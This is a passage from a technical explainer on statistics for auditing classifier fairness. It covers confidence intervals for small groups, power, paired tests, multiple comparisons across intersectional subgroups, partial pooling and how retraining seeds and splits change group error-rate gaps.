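A 95% Wilson interval is close to a normal interval calculated after adding two errors and two correct calls to the data, which Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) mention in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* as a way to remember what the formula does.

### When the normal interval and the bootstrap fail

The bootstrap is a popular alternative that needs no formula. A computer draws n people from the sample at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculates the error rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

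The bootstrap works poorly in a small sample because there are too few errors to resample. If the sample has 2 errors in 25, about 12% of the redrawn samples contain no errors, and the interval runs from 0% to 20%. The lower limit is impossible because the classifier has already made two errors, and the upper limit is five percentage points below the Wilson interval's. If the sample has no errors, neither does any redrawn sample, and the interval is just 0%.

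Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often each kind of interval contains the true rate in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval in large samples. They studied language model tests, but the arithmetic is the same for any right-or-wrong outcome. They drew 100 true accuracy rates at random between 0% and 100% and, for each rate, simulated 200 test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely in small samples. Wilson intervals did well, and so did Bayesian intervals, which start by treating every rate as equally likely and then update on the data.

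Those results average over all possible rates. Face recognition evaluations mostly involve error rates near zero, where Fogliato and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals could miss the true rate far more often than they should.

Researchers have not agreed on how large a sample must be for the normal interval to be safe. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare how often a group and everyone else get a favorable decision. They use the normal method only if the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favorable and 30 unfavorable decisions. Bowyer and colleagues name no cut-off and recommend the better methods at every sample size. Their advice seems more sensible, since a Wilson interval takes no longer to compute than a normal one.

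### When a group has no errors

A classifier that makes no errors on a small group may still have a substantial error rate for that group. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of classifying 60 people correctly in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so 60 people with no errors only just rules out a 5% rate at 95% confidence. For n people with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. This is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

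In the TikTok audit, the classifier missed none of the 62 harmful clips whose language was unidentified. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 4.8%, so the group's true false negative rate could be as high as the 4.7% observed for Vietnamese clips. To show that an error rate is below 1%, an evaluator must test about 300 people and find no errors.

The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong on the upper side. The Wilson interval allows 2.5% on each side, which is why its upper limit for 0 errors in 60 is 6% instead of 5%.

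### The gap between two groups

The two groups contain different people, so their sampling errors are independent and the squares of their standard errors add up. The 95% normal interval for a gap is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The smaller group usually contributes most of this sum. In the first section, classifier B's FPR gap was measured on 100 truly negative people in group Y and 400 in group X. The gap's standard error is 4.7 points, and testing an unlimited number of people from X would reduce it only to 4.6.

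For small groups, Bowyer and colleagues point to a better interval, published by Robert Newcombe in 1998. It combines the two groups' Wilson intervals. Its lower limit is the gap minus √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²], where l₁ is the lower Wilson limit for the first group and u₂ is the upper limit for the second. Its upper limit is the gap plus √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²]. In the TikTok audit, the FPR was 2 in 12 for clips in an unidentified language and 4 in 46 for English clips, a gap of 8 points. Newcombe's interval runs from −9 to 37 points, so we can't tell from the audit which group has the higher FPR.

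For measures that have no simple formula, *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) proposes shuffling people between the two groups many times and checking how often chance produces a gap as large, relative to its standard error, as the real one.

### How many people a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when a gap of a certain size is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Suppose the true FPRs are 10% and 15%. To be significant, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of samples to reach that point, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. Setting 5 points equal to 2.8 standard errors gives:

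n = 2.8² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² = 682

The evaluator therefore needs about 680 truly negative people from each group. If half of each group is truly negative, that means testing about 1,360 people per group. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more people. For example, telling 10% from 12.5% takes about 2,500 truly negative people per group.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows how quickly statistical power falls as a group gets smaller. A planted gap of 0.15 was significant in about 95% of runs when the subgroup had 120 people, but in only about 9% when it had 5. Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90% of the population gets an unfavorable decision, a group's disadvantage can be significant only if the group has at least 35 members, even when all of them are turned down.

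Subasi and Chudziak estimate from the gap they observed that their FPR comparison had about 11% power. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, argues that calculating power from an observed gap adds nothing to the test result, and that researchers should report the smallest difference their design could detect. Subasi and Chudziak also report that the smallest gap their test could detect with 80% power is about 36 to 41 points. For a gap that large, the classifier would have to flag nearly half of the harmless clips in an unidentified language.

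### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Two groups' error rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though readers often assume otherwise. Suppose the FPR is 10% in one group and 15% in another, each with 500 truly negative people. The Wilson intervals overlap, at 7.7% to 12.9% and 12.1% to 18.4%. But the interval for the gap is 0.9 to 9.1 points, which excludes zero, so the difference is significant.

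If two error rates each have a margin of error of about 3 points, the margin for the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, about 4 points. Requiring the intervals not to overlap adds the two margins, to about 6 points, which is too strict because two samples are rarely both off by their full margins in opposite directions.

Subasi and Chudziak attribute the lack of significance in their TikTok comparison to overlapping intervals. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant, but their conclusion still holds because they also ran Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The p-value was 0.59, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large 59% of the time if the true rates were equal.

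Evaluators can also read too much into a significant result. *Evaluation*, a chapter of a manual for the audit module of the statistics program JASP, tests whether COMPAS has the same FPR for six ethnic groups in a dataset of about 6,000 offenders. It reports a p-value below 0.001 and concludes that the algorithm is unfair to at least one group. The test shows only that the rates differ by more than chance would explain, and Chouldechova's equation shows that unequal base rates could be the reason.

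### Two classifiers tested on the same people

When two classifiers judge the same people, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by matching their results person by person. Suppose classifiers F and G are tested on 100 truly negative people from group Y and 400 from group X.

| Group | Only F wrong | Only G wrong | Both wrong | Both right | FPR of F | FPR of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
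| Y (100 people) | 10 | 1 | 8 | 81 | 18% | 9% |
| X (400 people) | 8 | 4 | 16 | 372 | 6% | 5% |

McNemar's test uses only the people on whom the classifiers disagree. Group Y has 11 such people, and F is wrong about 10 of them. If the two classifiers had the same FPR, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1, in either direction, would be 24 in 2,048, or 1.2%. G's FPR in group Y is therefore significantly lower than F's.

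The software package *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which compares language models, uses this exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. With 25 or more, it uses an approximation in which the difference is significant at the 5% level if (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84, where b and c are the two counts of disagreements. Running the test only on people who are truly positive compares the FNRs instead.

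An evaluator who treated the results as coming from two separate samples of 100 would miss the difference in group Y. The 95% interval for the 9-point difference would run from −0.4 to 18.4 points. Matching the results narrows it to between 2.7 and 15.3, because some people are hard for both classifiers and those errors cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula:

SE of the difference = √(SE_F² + SE_G² − 2 × r × SE_F × SE_G)

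Here r is the correlation between the two classifiers' errors. It is 0.58 in group Y and reduces the standard error from 4.8 to 3.2 points.

McNemar's test in group Y doesn't compare the gaps, since it ignores group X. F's gap between the groups is 12 points and G's is 4. To find out whether that 8-point difference could be chance, the evaluator can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 people from group Y and 400 from group X, with replacement, keeping both classifiers' predictions for each person together.
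2. Calculate both classifiers' FPRs in both groups, then each classifier's gap, then the difference between the gaps.
3. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

The interval is about 2 to 15 points, so G's gap is smaller than F's by more than chance would explain. Without the pairing, the interval would be about −2 to 18 points, which includes zero.

Zhang and Chu used a paired bootstrap to compare two versions of a language model that predicted employment status from 20,000 Californian survey records. They measured the gap between men and women as the difference in true positive rates or false positive rates, whichever was larger. The gap was 3.9 points for the version with less precise arithmetic and 5.2 for the other, so only the less precise version passed a 5-point limit. But the bootstrap interval for the change in the gap ran from a fall of 2.7 points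 to a rise of 0.2, so the improvement may be due to chance. The less precise version also classified 54% of people as positive, compared with 45% for the other. When Zhang and Chu matched these rates, the gap fell by only 0.3 points.

Paired tests need each classifier's prediction for every person. Chandrahas wanted to compare nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions, but only their overall scores were public, so the comparison used an unpaired test. In three of the eight pairs of models ranked next to each other, that test could not distinguish one model from the other. A buyer should therefore ask vendors for individual predictions as well as error rates.

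### Several records of one person

All the formulas so far treat errors as independent. That assumption fails when a test set has several photographs or hospital visits per person. If a face recognition system misreads one photograph of a woman, it is more likely to misread other photographs of her. Five photographs of each of 100 people therefore contain less information about the error rate than one photograph of each of 500 people.

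When a test set has several records per person, the effective sample size is the number of records divided by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per person and ρ is the correlation between records of the same person. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 500 photographs give about as much information as 167 independent ones. If the system makes 40 errors on the 500 photographs, the Wilson interval for its error rate widens from 5.9%–10.7% to 4.8%–13.1%. Adding photographs of new people narrows the interval more than adding photographs of the same people.

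In a bootstrap, the evaluator should draw people instead of records, and include all of a person's records each time that person is drawn. Zhang and Chu did this with hospital data, drawing from 13,998 patients instead of their 19,938 hospital stays. Another option is to keep only one record per person, though this makes the dataset smaller. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) did so in a chest X-ray example for *meval*, a toolbox for analyzing medical imaging models. They wanted to reduce labeling errors, but keeping one image per person also removed the dependence between images.

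Error rates are harder to estimate for face matching because each comparison involves two photographs. Fifty people with five photographs each provide over 30,000 comparisons between different people, but these all reuse the same 50 faces. In simulations by Fogliato and colleagues, Wilson intervals that treated the comparisons as independent were too narrow, and for false matches the problem got worse as the sample grew. In one example, two algorithms appeared to differ even though their actual false match rates were the same.

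Fogliato and colleagues recommend keeping the Wilson formula but replacing n with an effective sample size, p(1 − p) divided by a variance estimate that allows for repeated faces. This worked well in the simulations but was less reliable on a set of police mugshots, where the intervals sometimes contained the true rate less often than they should have. One possible reason is that photographs of different people taken on the same day share a camera and lighting.

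### Showing that two groups fare alike

Showing that two groups have similar error rates requires an equivalence test, not just a non-significant gap. The evaluator must first set a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, before seeing the results. The test then checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin in either direction. The rates are considered equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

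The table shows three invented comparisons with a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Truly negative people per group | FPRs | 95% interval for the gap | 90% interval for the gap | Significant difference? | Shown to be equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% and 11% | −5.0 to 7.0 | −4.0 to 6.0 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 10% and 11% | −1.7 to 3.7 | −1.3 to 3.3 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10% and 12% | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Yes | Yes |

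With 200 people per group, the evaluator can't tell whether the error rates differ or whether they are within the margin of each other. With 10,000 per group, the evaluator can tell that the rates differ, but by less than the margin.

Showing equivalence also takes a lot of data. If both groups' true FPRs are 10%, an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 points of each other requires about 620 truly negative people per group, and a 2-point margin requires about 3,900. The margin should depend on the harm an error does, so a 5-point margin that is acceptable for a marketing tool may be far too wide for a bail decision. Zhang and Chu used a 5-point margin in their equivalence tests, but they describe their 5-point limit on gaps as a diagnostic criterion, not a standard of fairness.

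When a subgroup is too small to support either conclusion, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling the result unresolved. The evaluator can collect more data, pool the subgroup with others, or look for other evidence, such as which features the classifier uses. For example, Subasi and Chudziak found that their classifier, which reads only a fixed amount of text from each clip, read a median of 57% of the text in Vietnamese clips and 76% in English ones. The difference was significant, but they did not show that it changed any decisions.

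### What the intervals leave out

A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so wrong labels can put the true rate well outside it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people recorded as negative are in fact positive, and a classifier flags 8% of the 950 who are actually negative and 80% of the other 50. The evaluator would count 116 false positives and report an FPR of 11.6%, with an interval of 9.8% to 13.7%. The true FPR is 8%, and testing more people with equally error-prone labels would only narrow the interval around 11.6%.

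An unrepresentative sample causes the same problem. Zhang and Chu state that their intervals describe the benchmark records, not the population. When they weighted the employment survey to match the population, the gap between men and women for the model with precise arithmetic fell from 5.2 to 3.5 points, which changed the result from a fail to a pass. The intervals also leave out how much the classifier's error rates would change if the developer retrained it.

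## Comparing many small groups at once

Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 intersectional subgroups. A test set of 10,000 people has an average of 250 per subgroup, but some subgroups will be much smaller. Suppose an ethnic group makes up 5% of the test set, people over 80 make up 10%, and half of the people are women. If these attributes are unrelated, the test set has only 25 women over 80 from that ethnic group. With a base rate of 20%, five of them are truly positive, so the evaluator has to estimate their FNR from five people.

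Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and race, 8 had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Some audits may need far more groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups formed by combining three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

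Evaluators often drop the smallest cells or merge them into a category such as "other", and New York City's rules on hiring tools let auditors leave out categories with less than 2% of the data. But the developer probably had little training data from the same groups, so the classifier may perform worst on them. Merging a cell can hide its high error rate almost as well as dropping it. If a cell has 20 truly negative people and an FPR of 40%, and the evaluator merges it with 180 truly negative people whose FPR is 10%, the combined FPR is 13%. But if the evaluator keeps every cell separate, some small cells will have very high or very low error rates by chance.

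### Why more groups produce a larger gap

Suppose a classifier has a true FPR of 10% in every group, and the evaluator tests it on 100 truly negative people from each. Each observed FPR has a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100), or 3 points. The true gap between groups is zero, and the observed gap, the highest rate minus the lowest, can't be negative, so chance can only increase it. The average observed gap is 1.13 standard errors with two groups, 3.08 with ten and 3.73 with twenty.

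| Number of groups | Average gap from chance alone | Gap that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 15 points |

With forty groups, the average gap is 13 points. The gap is also larger when the groups are smaller. With ten groups that each have 25 people whose true label is negative, it averages 18 points.

This makes it risky to compare classifiers that vendors tested on different groups. If one vendor reports a 3-point gap between men and women and another reports a 9-point gap across ten ethnic groups, both classifiers may still treat every group alike. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) point out that the same mistake can arise with a single classifier. An evaluator might conclude that its performance varies more by language than by age only because the data include more languages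 than age bands.

Testing both classifiers on the same people and groups removes most of the problem. Some of it remains if their error rates differ, because sampling error depends on the error rate. A classifier with a true FPR of 20% in every group has a standard error of 4 points per group, which produces an average gap of 12 points between the highest and lowest of ten groups. This is another reason to match operating points before comparing gaps.

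### Subtracting the part due to chance

Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people, split evenly into anywhere from 5 to 150 groups. They tried six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest, and all six overstated the true differences. They could calculate the size of the overstatement for one summary, the variance of the groups' rates. On average, the observed variance exceeds the true variance by the mean of the squared standard errors, so subtracting that mean corrects it.

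For example, if the FPRs of ten groups have a variance of 25 squared points and each FPR has a standard error of 3 points, chance accounts for 9 of the 25. The remaining 16 correspond to a true standard deviation of 4 points, compared with the observed 5. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the evaluator reports zero.

A bootstrap interval for the corrected variance is still too high, because resampling adds more sampling error to what is already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract about twice as much from the variance in each bootstrap sample. They tested this "double correction" on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups, with 1,000 repetitions. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance. Ranges cover the results for equal and unequal group sizes.

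| True accuracy of the groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 0% | 0% | 99.3–99.7% |
| From 10% to 90% | 10–15% | 60–68% | 93–95% |

They also tried the correction on a classifier that predicts from 1994 census records whether people earned more than $50,000. Eight age bands and five racial groups made 40 cells. Without the correction, the true positive rate appeared to vary significantly by race and by age. With it, the intervals for both race and age included zero. This doesn't prove that the groups fare alike, since the oldest age band had only about 0.1% of the test set. A variance also doesn't show which group is worse off, so the evaluator still needs each group's rate.

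### The price of testing every group

If the evaluator tests forty groups at the 5% level, two on average will differ significantly from the rest even if the classifier performs equally well on all of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, if the tests are independent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, to count as significant. This makes real differences harder to detect. A gap with an 80% chance of being significant in a single test has only a 34% chance after the correction, and getting back to 80% takes about twice as many people in every group.

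Two other methods are less strict. With the Holm–Bonferroni method, the evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 5%. It suits screening, where a false alarm leads only to a second look.

Running fewer tests also helps, since comparing every pair of forty groups takes 780 tests. In *meval*, the medical imaging toolbox, Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each subgroup with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it, and apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. For example, they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over. This leaves out younger men and older women, so the test can't separate the effect of age from that of sex.

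Users of the *meval* software set the minimum subgroup size and the maximum number of attributes to combine when defining subgroups. The software ranks the subgroups by p-value and by the size of the difference, adds the two ranks and displays the subgroups with the best totals. In a test on skin lesion images, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but AUC did not. The differences in accuracy were mainly due to different base rates.

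A display like this is useful for exploring data, but the groups at the top are there partly by luck, so their differences will tend to shrink in new data. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), which uses decision trees to find subgroups where a clinical model performs differently, recommends checking those subgroups on independent data. It also suggests excluding the smallest subgroups step by step to see whether the pattern persists.

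### How partial pooling works

Partial pooling improves a small group's estimate by borrowing information from related groups. Survey statisticians have used a standard version since 1979 to estimate figures for small areas. It has four steps:

1. Calculate each group's error rate and standard error.
2. Estimate how much the groups truly differ, for example with the corrected variance above.
3. Predict each group's rate from the other groups. The simplest prediction is the overall average.
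4. Take a weighted average of the group's own rate and the prediction.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give the weight on the group's own rate as:

w = σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the true variance of the groups around their predictions, and d is the square of the group's standard error. A larger group has a smaller d, so its own data get more weight.

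Suppose the predicted FPR is 10% and the true standard deviation is 4 percentage points. The table shows three groups, each with an observed FPR of 24%. Here d is calculated from the predicted rate, and the prediction and the standard deviation are treated as known.

| Truly negative people | Raw FPR and 95% interval | Weight on own rate | Pooled FPR and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24% (11% to 43%) | 0.31 | 14% (8% to 21%) |
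| 100 | 24% (17% to 33%) | 0.64 | 19% (14% to 24%) |
| 400 | 24% (20% to 28%) | 0.88 | 22% (20% to 25%) |

*MESD* (2026), which measures whether a model's explanations are equally stable across groups, gives the weight as n/(n + λ), where n is the group's size and λ controls the amount of pooling. In the example above, λ would be 56, so a group with 56 truly negative people would get half its estimate from its own data.

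### Tests of pooling methods

The overall average is a poor prediction of a cell's rate if, say, the classifier is worse for all older people. Structured regression, developed by Herlihy and colleagues, predicts the rate from the cell's race, age and sex, and from other information such as how often its patients had been in the hospital. It also has a separate term for each cell, and a penalty keeps that term small unless the cell's own data support a larger one.

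They tested the method on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, drew 20 samples of 5,000, and compared the estimates with the true figures for six measures, including the FPR and FNR. Structured regression was much more accurate than using each cell's raw rate, especially for cells with 25 patients or fewer. Two older pooling methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, did about as well overall, though structured regression tended to be best for small cells. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Another regression method had even narrower intervals, but they failed to contain the true value too often.

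*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) represents each cell's rate as the sum of an overall effect, an effect for each attribute and an effect for each combination of attributes. It estimates from the data how large each kind of effect tends to be, which determines how strongly to pool. It can also use group averages from other organizations that have tested the same model.

On hospital and income data, SureMap was more accurate than raw rates, a single overall average, a James–Stein method and structured regression. On speech recordings, it only matched the James–Stein method. The largest improvements came from sharing data. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier in California and tested it in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, SureMap's average error was roughly half that of raw rates in a typical state, but higher than that of raw rates in two.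 In 20 sets of speech recordings, SureMap cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Khodak and colleagues didn't score cells with fewer than 40 people because they had no reliable true rate for those cells, so the results don't show how well SureMap works for the rarest groups.

Kawano and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. The typical error of the raw estimates was 8.2 percentage points, and pooling them toward a common average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and pooled related tasks together. The study covered types of task, not demographic groups, but the result suggests that an evaluator needs a good prediction as well as a formula for the weights.

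Evaluators can check whether pooling helps on their own data. Kawano and colleagues divide the sample into five parts, make estimates from four and compare them with the rates in the fifth. They then subtract the sampling error in the comparison, because those rates are noisy too. Over 100 repeated samples, choosing a method with this check worked about as well as using half the budget for a separate validation sample, and the check gave a much more accurate estimate of the chosen method's error.

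### Tests that adapt to group size

Some researchers change the test rather than the estimates. Ferrara and colleagues use the normal method for larger groups and a Bayesian interval for smaller ones. In one audit of an income classifier, a group had only two people, girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other". The normal interval for the difference between their selection rate and everyone else's ran from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which is far too narrow for two people. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to 49 points.

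They compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points on income, reoffending, credit and school data, randomly splitting each dataset 20 times. For one small group in the reoffending data, the fixed limit flagged a violation in about half the splits, while their test never did. For one large group in the income data, the fixed limit missed a significant difference. These results concern decisions about whether to flag a violation, so they don't show that the test estimates error rates more accurately. An evaluator who applies it to forty groups still has to correct for forty tests.

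*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* builds on this work with a score called significant excess, the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval around a group's gap. If a gap is 12 points with an interval of 3 to 21, the excess is 3 points. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. The paper also proposes SAFER, a training method that mainly penalizes differences too large for chance to explain.

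The paper compares SAFER with six other fairness interventions on five datasets with 32 to 285 cells, counting only settings that at least halved the average excess of an ordinary model. SAFER had the lowest log loss, a measure of prediction error, on all five. Its log loss on income data was 0.383, against 0.411 for the next best, but its lead on German credit data was only 0.535 to 0.536. The comparison somewhat favors SAFER, because its training targets the kind of excess used in the scoring. Trying to remove gaps that come from noise can ruin a classifier's predictions. When the team removed the allowance for chance, log loss on the German data rose from about 0.53 to 0.69 at a strong penalty, no better than giving everyone a 50% probability.

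When used to compare classifiers, significant excess has the opposite fault to the ordinary gap, because a vendor could look fairer by testing fewer people. With a quarter as many people, the interval of 3 to 21 points would widen to about −6 to 30, and the excess would drop to zero.

An earlier proposal, to multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, has a similar fault. In an example from Himmelreich and colleagues, a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is only 0.7 points. Collecting more data until the group makes up 2% doubles the weighted gap, even though the model hasn't changed.

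### When pooling hides a real disadvantage

Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that pooling biases estimates toward smaller differences and can make a model look fairer than it is. If the group of 25 in the pooling table had a true FPR of 30%, its pooled estimate would average 16%, which would hide most of its 20-point disadvantage.

A raw rate from 25 people is also unreliable, and pooling reduces the average error across groups. But that doesn't help a group that differs greatly from the others. In this example, the typical error is about 9 points for the raw estimate and 14 for the pooled one.

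Khodak and colleagues' reply is to show confidence intervals, which is necessary but may not be enough. If the group's observed FPR were also 30%, the pooled interval would run from about 10% to 23% and miss the true rate. An interval method can capture the true rate 95% of the time on average across groups and still often miss it for an unusual group.

Pooling by attribute helps if the disadvantage is shared. If a classifier is worse for all women and all Black people, results from both groups improve the estimate for Black women. But a disadvantage can also be specific to Black women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe discrimination against them that neither race nor gender explains alone. A disadvantage of that kind appears only in the data for Black women, and pooling gives that data less weight when the group is small.

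Himmelreich and colleagues suggest setting a minimum accuracy for every group and deciding who bears the burden of proof. Under their "optimist's" test, the model passes unless the data show that some group is below the minimum. Under the "pessimist's" test, it passes only if the data show that every group is above it. Suppose the minimum is 75% and the model is right about 21 of 25 people in a group, or 84%. The margin of error at their chosen confidence level is 12 points, so for this group the model passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. With 400 people and the same accuracy, it would pass both. The pessimist's test seems better for decisions about jail or medical care, because it gives the developer a reason to collect more data on small groups.

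### What to publish

The evaluator should publish the number of truly positive and truly negative people in every cell, along with the number of false positives and false negatives. The table should include empty cells because they show which groups the test left out. If a count could identify someone, the evaluator can give a range such as "fewer than five".

The report should give each group's raw error rates and pooled estimates, both with intervals, and explain the pooling method. If it also gives the gap between the highest and lowest rates, it should state how large a gap chance alone would produce with the same groups. It should use the same groups and pooling method for every classifier it compares, because pooling only one classifier's results would make its gaps look smaller.

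Before seeing any results, the evaluator should write down which attributes to cross, the smallest group to test and how to correct for multiple tests. The report can still include groups that the evaluator notices later, but only as leads to check on new data.

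## What retraining experiments show about seeds, splits and tuning

A table of error rates describes one trained classifier. If the developer trained it again on the same data, the new version would make some different mistakes, and the gap between groups might be larger or smaller. A buyer who tests two finished products and uses them unchanged can mostly ignore this variation, but it matters a great deal when a vendor retrains its product every few months or a researcher claims that one training method produces smaller gaps than another.

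To measure this variation, researchers train many classifiers on the same dataset. Some experiments change the split, which is the division of people into training and test sets. Others change the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so determines, for example, the order in which the training data is processed. Others change the hyperparameters, the settings a developer picks before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. Tuning is the search for good settings.

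### Splits and untuned baselines

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, compared four fairness interventions with ordinary classifiers on five datasets about income, credit, reoffending and promotion. They split each dataset randomly ten times, with two thirds for training and one third for testing, and used the same ten splits for every method. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and each method's results varied widely from split to split. On income data, the method that seemed to best balance accuracy with similar selection rates for men and women might still be a poor choice because its fairness score varied so much. Friedler and colleagues advised against judging a method on one split.

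A new split changes both the training set and the test set. In a small dataset, changing the test set alone can change the gap substantially. The German Credit dataset has 1,000 people, of whom about 31% are women and 30% are bad credit risks. If the share of bad risks is the same for both sexes, a test set of 200 has about 19 women and 41 men who are bad risks. Suppose a classifier misses half of them in each group. The standard error of the FNR gap is then 14 points, so the gap would vary widely between test sets even without retraining.

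*FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) found two faults in the code behind the 2018 comparison. Friedler and colleagues had tuned the fairness interventions but left the ordinary classifiers at their default settings. They had also chosen the interventions' settings based on test-set results, which a developer can't do in practice because nobody knows the outcomes of future cases.

To see how much tuning matters, Schelter and colleagues did 1,344 runs on the German Credit data with 16 seeds. They combined logistic regression and decision trees with several fairness interventions, and ran them with and without tuning. Tuning meant choosing the best of 12 settings for logistic regression or 72 for decision trees, using only the training data. In many cases it raised accuracy and made the gaps between groups vary less. They suggest that the variation in the earlier comparison might come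 from the lack of tuning. That is probably part of the reason, but their evidence comes from one dataset with 200 people in each test set, and tuning can't remove the variation that comes from testing different people.

Failing to scale the numeric features was a simpler omission, but it did more damage. In 216 runs on the smallest of the five datasets, which covers 118 firefighters, logistic regression without scaling was often less than 50% accurate. Almost any intervention would look good compared with that baseline.

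### What a random seed changes

The effect of the seed is easier to isolate, because the test set can stay the same. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained a small neural network on one fixed split of US census data to predict income. They averaged the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate. Over 50 runs that differed only in their random elements, this average varied widely while overall performance hardly changed.

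A neural network starts with random weights and goes through the training data many times, in a newly shuffled order each time. Each pass is called an epoch. When Ganesh and colleagues changed only the starting weights, the gap between groups rose and fell at nearly the same epochs in every run, with an average correlation of 0.94 between runs. When they changed only the order of the data, the correlation was 0.04. They got similar results for employment data and photographs of faces, so the order of the data seems to matter far more than the starting weights.

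Ganesh and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, training adjusts the network's weights after every small batch of people, and the last batches before it stops have a strong influence. When they trained 1,000 saved networks with different histories on the same further batches, the networks' gaps became more alike as the number of shared batches grew. Second, these late adjustments mostly affect uncertain predictions, and predictions are less certain for groups with few training examples. High-earning women were the smallest group in the income data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once in the later epochs was almost twice that of any other group. The test set also has fewer of them, so each changed prediction has a larger effect on their error rate.

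This suggests that a developer can measure the variation from one training run instead of 50, by saving the network after each of its later epochs and calculating the gap for every saved version. Ganesh and colleagues compared the gaps from epochs 100 to 300 of one run with the final gaps of separate runs. The two cumulative distributions never differed by more than 7 percentage points. The method works for classifiers that learn in epochs, but it doesn't show how a different split would affect the gap.

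*An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Ganesh, 2023), a later study of image classifiers, reported that accuracy for a minority group varied by 11.16 points across trained models, while overall accuracy varied by 1.63 points. The minority group consisted of grayscale pictures of things such as airplanes and cats, not people, and the training set showed these things mostly in color. The models differed in their hyperparameters as well as their seeds, although the seed was the most consistent source of variation.

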